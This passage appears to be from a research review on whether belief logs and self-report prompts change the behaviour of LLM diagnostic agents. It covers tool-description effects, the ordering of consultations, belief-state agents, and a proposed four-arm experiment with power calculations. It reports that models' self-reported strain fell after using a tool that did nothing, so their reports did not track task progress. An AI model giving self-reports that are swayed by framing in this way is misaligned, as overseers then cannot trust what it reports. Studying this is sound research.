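An agent receives a description of each tool it can use, including any logging tool. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, tested how these descriptions affect what agents report about themselves. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 had to submit data that would pass a check. The task was impossible because the check rejected every submission, each time for a new reason. In each tool call, the models had to include a phrase describing their current state and a rating of strain from 1 to 7.

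In one condition, the models also had a tool described as clearing accumulated strain and returning the system to a neutral state. It only returned a message confirming the reset. In the other condition, they had a status tool that reported that the system was working normally. The ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points after a model used the reset tool, with drops ranging from 0.38 for GPT-5.1 to 1.52 for Gemini. They fell by 0 to 0.57 points after a model used the status tool. When Szeider kept the reset tool's description but made its message neutral, the ratings still fell by 1.29 points.

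Some of this drop may be due to when the models used the reset tool. Its description recommended using it at moments of high strain, and an unusually high rating tends to be followed by a lower one whatever happens in between. The status tool had no such recommendation, so it doesn't fully control for this. But over a whole session, Grok's average rating rose by 1.26 points when the reset tool was available and by 2.78 when the status tool was. The timing of tool use can't easily explain that difference, because the experimenter, not the model, decided which tool was available.

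The description affected behaviour as well as reports. The reset tool made up 32.2% of Grok's calls and the status tool 10.0%, although neither could help with the task. When the models were told to treat the language about strain as cosmetic and to rate only task progress, Gemini's and Grok's ratings still fell after a reset. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped using the reset tool under the same instruction, so an instruction about how to report also changed which tools the model used.

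Szeider points out that the lower ratings could still be faithful. A sugar pill can reduce the pain a patient feels, so a patient who then reports less pain is reporting accurately. The description might similarly have changed some state inside the model, and the ratings then reflected that change. Either way, the ratings didn't measure progress on the task.

The study asked about strain rather than probabilities, and every run required reports, so it can't show how reporting affected behaviour. It does give developers a reason to describe a logging tool plainly. Describing the tool as "for checking that you have not settled on a diagnosis too early" would act as an instruction to keep testing, so a comparison of runs with and without the tool would measure the effect of that instruction as well as the effect of logging.

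### The order of questions and consultations

Moore and colleagues simulated consultations about an abrupt psychiatric illness that follows an infection, and these include examples of both effects. They asked their belief questions outside the consultations, so if two wordings give different answers at the same point, the difference comes from how the belief was measured.

In one version of the question, the paediatrician agent gave only its stance on whether infection had triggered the illness. In another, it listed the most likely diagnoses first. After the tenth consultation, its stance was "skeptical" in both versions. After the fifteenth, it was "neutral" when the agent gave only its stance and "believes" when it listed diagnoses first. Moore and colleagues suggest that after listing diagnoses, the agent tries to make its stance consistent with the list. Asking for a list and a verdict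 in the same log entry could produce the same consistency.

In a separate experiment, they changed the order in which a neurologist, a psychiatrist and a rheumatologist saw the child. They ran each of the six possible orders three times, with 16 consultations per run, and scored belief in an infectious cause from 0 to 10. Scores ranged from about 3 to 8. The paediatrician's score rose significantly after a first block of consultations with the rheumatologist, but not after a first block with the neurologist or the psychiatrist. The rheumatologist's score was higher when the neurologist had gone first than when the psychiatrist had.

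These differences don't show that order matters when the evidence stays the same. The simulator releases a laboratory result only after a doctor orders the test, so changing the order of the specialists also changed which results were available and when. The specialists also wrote different notes in the shared record. With 18 runs in total, the comparison between particular orders is uncertain too.

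The notes are the closest thing in this study to a belief log. Moore and colleagues report that an early note strongly influenced later reasoning, even when new evidence contradicted it, and that hiding such notes reduced the influence. They also found that agents revised their conclusions most reliably when confronted with a contradiction, for example by another agent's challenge or a record template that prompted them to reconcile conflicting results. They give no figures for either observation. If both hold, a log that records only the leading diagnosis could entrench it, while one that also prompts for the evidence against it could make the agent more likely to revise it.

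### Agents that write down beliefs in order to act better

Some developers have models write down their beliefs because they expect this to change behaviour. *Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes PoS, a system in which an agent maintains a written account of the situation, with a confidence for each inference and a list of what it still needs to find out. The agent uses this account to choose its next action. A second component checks each update for contradictions and for claims the evidence doesn't support.

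The software also uses the recorded confidences to detect when a diagnostic agent is stuck. After each step, it calculates how far they have moved, using the formula for total variation distance. The finding in the three-disease case would be a movement of 0.27. If the confidences barely move over several steps while the same questions stay open, the software requires the agent to look for evidence that distinguishes between the remaining explanations. A report that understated every update could therefore trigger this requirement and change which test the agent ordered.

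Luo and colleagues tested PoS on two diagnostic benchmarks, one with clinical cases and one with software failures. The table gives the percentage of correct diagnoses on the clinical cases.

| Model | Full history, no written belief | PoS without the rule for getting unstuck | Complete PoS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 38.9 | 42.4 | 45.0 |
| Kimi-K3 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 54.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 46.9 | 48.5 | 52.2 |

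The written belief and its checks account for only 1.7 to 3.5 points of the improvement. Even this gain can't be attributed to writing the belief alone, because PoS also gives the agent the written account to work from and uses much more computation. On the software failures, PoS used about five times as many tokens as the agent with the full history. The experiment did not include an arm in which writing the beliefs was the only change.

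Luo and colleagues cite several other agents built on the same idea, including one that reflects on its current state relative to its goal before each action and one that continually updates a summary of its beliefs in ordinary language. Li, Chang and Garcia's comparison of training with and without written beliefs is better controlled. Written beliefs helped a great deal in two of its three games.

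If writing down a belief can improve an agent's choices, a developer can't assume that asking for one just for the record won't change those choices. But the improvement may depend on instructing or training the agent to use the belief, and an agent that simply logs probabilities might ignore them. A developer can find out only by comparing otherwise identical runs with and without the report.

### A test with four arms

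None of the studies above compared the same agent with and without a belief log over a full consultation. A suitable experiment would run one agent on the same kind of cases in four arms.

| Arm | What the agent's context contains | Where the reports come from |
|---|---|---|
| No log | The consultation | None |
| Belief log | The consultation, the logging tool and an entry before every action | The log |
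| Neutral log | The consultation, a similar tool and irrelevant entries of equal length | None |
| Forks only | The consultation | Copies of the conversation |

The neutral log is needed because a belief log also adds tokens, a pause before each action and another tool to call. The neutral entries should come at the same points and have the same length as the belief entries, but record something useless for diagnosis, such as the appointment's reference number and the clinic's address. They shouldn't summarise the symptoms, because that could help the agent remember them. The irrelevant ratings in Double and Birney's 2019 experiment served the same purpose. Their result suggests an optional fifth arm in which the irrelevant entries use words such as "confident" and "likely".

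Outputs of equal length can take different amounts of computation. A reasoning model may generate more hidden reasoning tokens before it writes probabilities than before it copies an address, so the researchers should also record the number of these tokens. If the belief log led to better diagnoses and much more reasoning, the extra reasoning could be the cause of the improvement.

The three main outcomes are the choice of test, the turn at which the agent stops, and the accuracy of the final diagnosis. All three are necessary because an agent might reach the right diagnosis equally often but order more tests. Similarly, the base models in Zhang and colleagues' study kept their accuracy while their probabilities shifted. The first test is the easiest choice to compare, because every run of a case starts from the same facts. Later choices depend on earlier ones, so a different first test can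 make two consultations diverge even if the log has no further effect.

Differences between the arms would then have fairly clear interpretations:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Both logs differ from no log in the same way | The extra text, tool or pause changes behaviour |
| Only the belief log differs | Asking for and writing beliefs changes behaviour |
| The forks-only arm differs from no log | The software has let something from the copies into the original |

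Accuracy needs the most runs. For two arms with accuracies p₁ and p₂, a standard formula for a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning that it would detect a real difference of that size four times in five, is:

runs per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a change from 70% to 75% requires 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.1875) ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,250 runs per arm and 5,000 in total. Detecting a change from 70% to 72% would require about 8,100 per arm. If the researchers compare each of the other three arms with the no-log arm and tighten the significance level to allow for the three comparisons, detecting the change to 75% requires about 1,660 runs per arm.

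The formula assumes the runs are independent. Five runs on each of 250 cases would give less information than single runs on 1,250 cases, because some cases are hard for the agent every time. Using the same cases in every arm can reduce the number of cases needed. If a belief log corrected the diagnosis in 10% of cases and introduced an error in 5%, about 470 cases would be enough to detect the 5-point gain. If the agent's diagnoses vary a lot when it repeats a case, the reduction is much smaller.

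Detecting a change in when the agent stops takes fewer runs than detecting a change in accuracy. If the number of turns has a standard deviation of 2, about 250 runs per arm would detect a difference of half a turn. An experiment large enough to detect a change in accuracy would therefore also detect small changes in stopping time.

Even if the experiment finds no difference, the log could still have a small effect. With 1,250 runs per arm and an accuracy of 70% in both, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −3.6 to 3.6 percentage points. The researchers could rule out a 5-point effect but not a 2-point one. They should decide before the experiment how large a change would matter for the log's purpose.

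The same runs can show how the log affects the reports. Before the first entry, the contexts of the belief-log and forks-only arms differ only by the logging tool and its instructions, so a difference between their first reports must come from those or from the form of the question. If later reports differ more, even when the agents have seen the same findings, the accumulated entries are the likely cause. Adding forks to the belief-log arm would also let researchers compare, at each step, what the agent writes in the log with what it reports when asked separately.

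### What forks remove and what they leave

A correctly built fork removes the first kind of reactivity, because nothing from the copy reaches the original run. Kumaran and colleagues relied on the same property when they measured a model's confidence and then hid its first answer. They point out that experimenters can't do this with people, who remember what they said. Yamin and colleagues get similar protection by using separate conversations for reports and decisions.

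Forks also prevent one question from affecting the next. If a developer asks about the same disease after every test in a single conversation, the repetition might suggest that the earlier answers were wrong. In a fork, the question appears only once. This works only if each fork contains a single question, since asking for a list and then a stance in the same fork can produce the effect Moore and colleagues found.

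The second kind of reactivity remains, because the question can still suggest a disease, act as evidence for it, or lead the model to work out a probability it had not worked out before. Asking in several ways at the same point gives some idea of how much the question affects the report. If the reports agree, the particular wording is probably not creating them, although something all the wordings share still could.

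A fork also keeps the agent's earlier actions in context, so the model may still give probabilities that fit the tests it has ordered. Deleting those orders would remove part of the state that the developer wants to measure.

Asking for a probability in a fork of the conversation can still change the model's behaviour if the software acts on the answer. In *MeDxAgent*, the controller ends the consultation once the agent's reported confidence reaches 95%. If a controller applied the same rule to a probability it asked for in a fork, the question would never enter the agent's context, but its wording would still help determine when the agent stops.

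Finally, if the version that will see patients keeps a belief log in its context, the developer should take the forks from that version. The entries may already have changed how it updates, so forks of an agent without a log may not update the same way.
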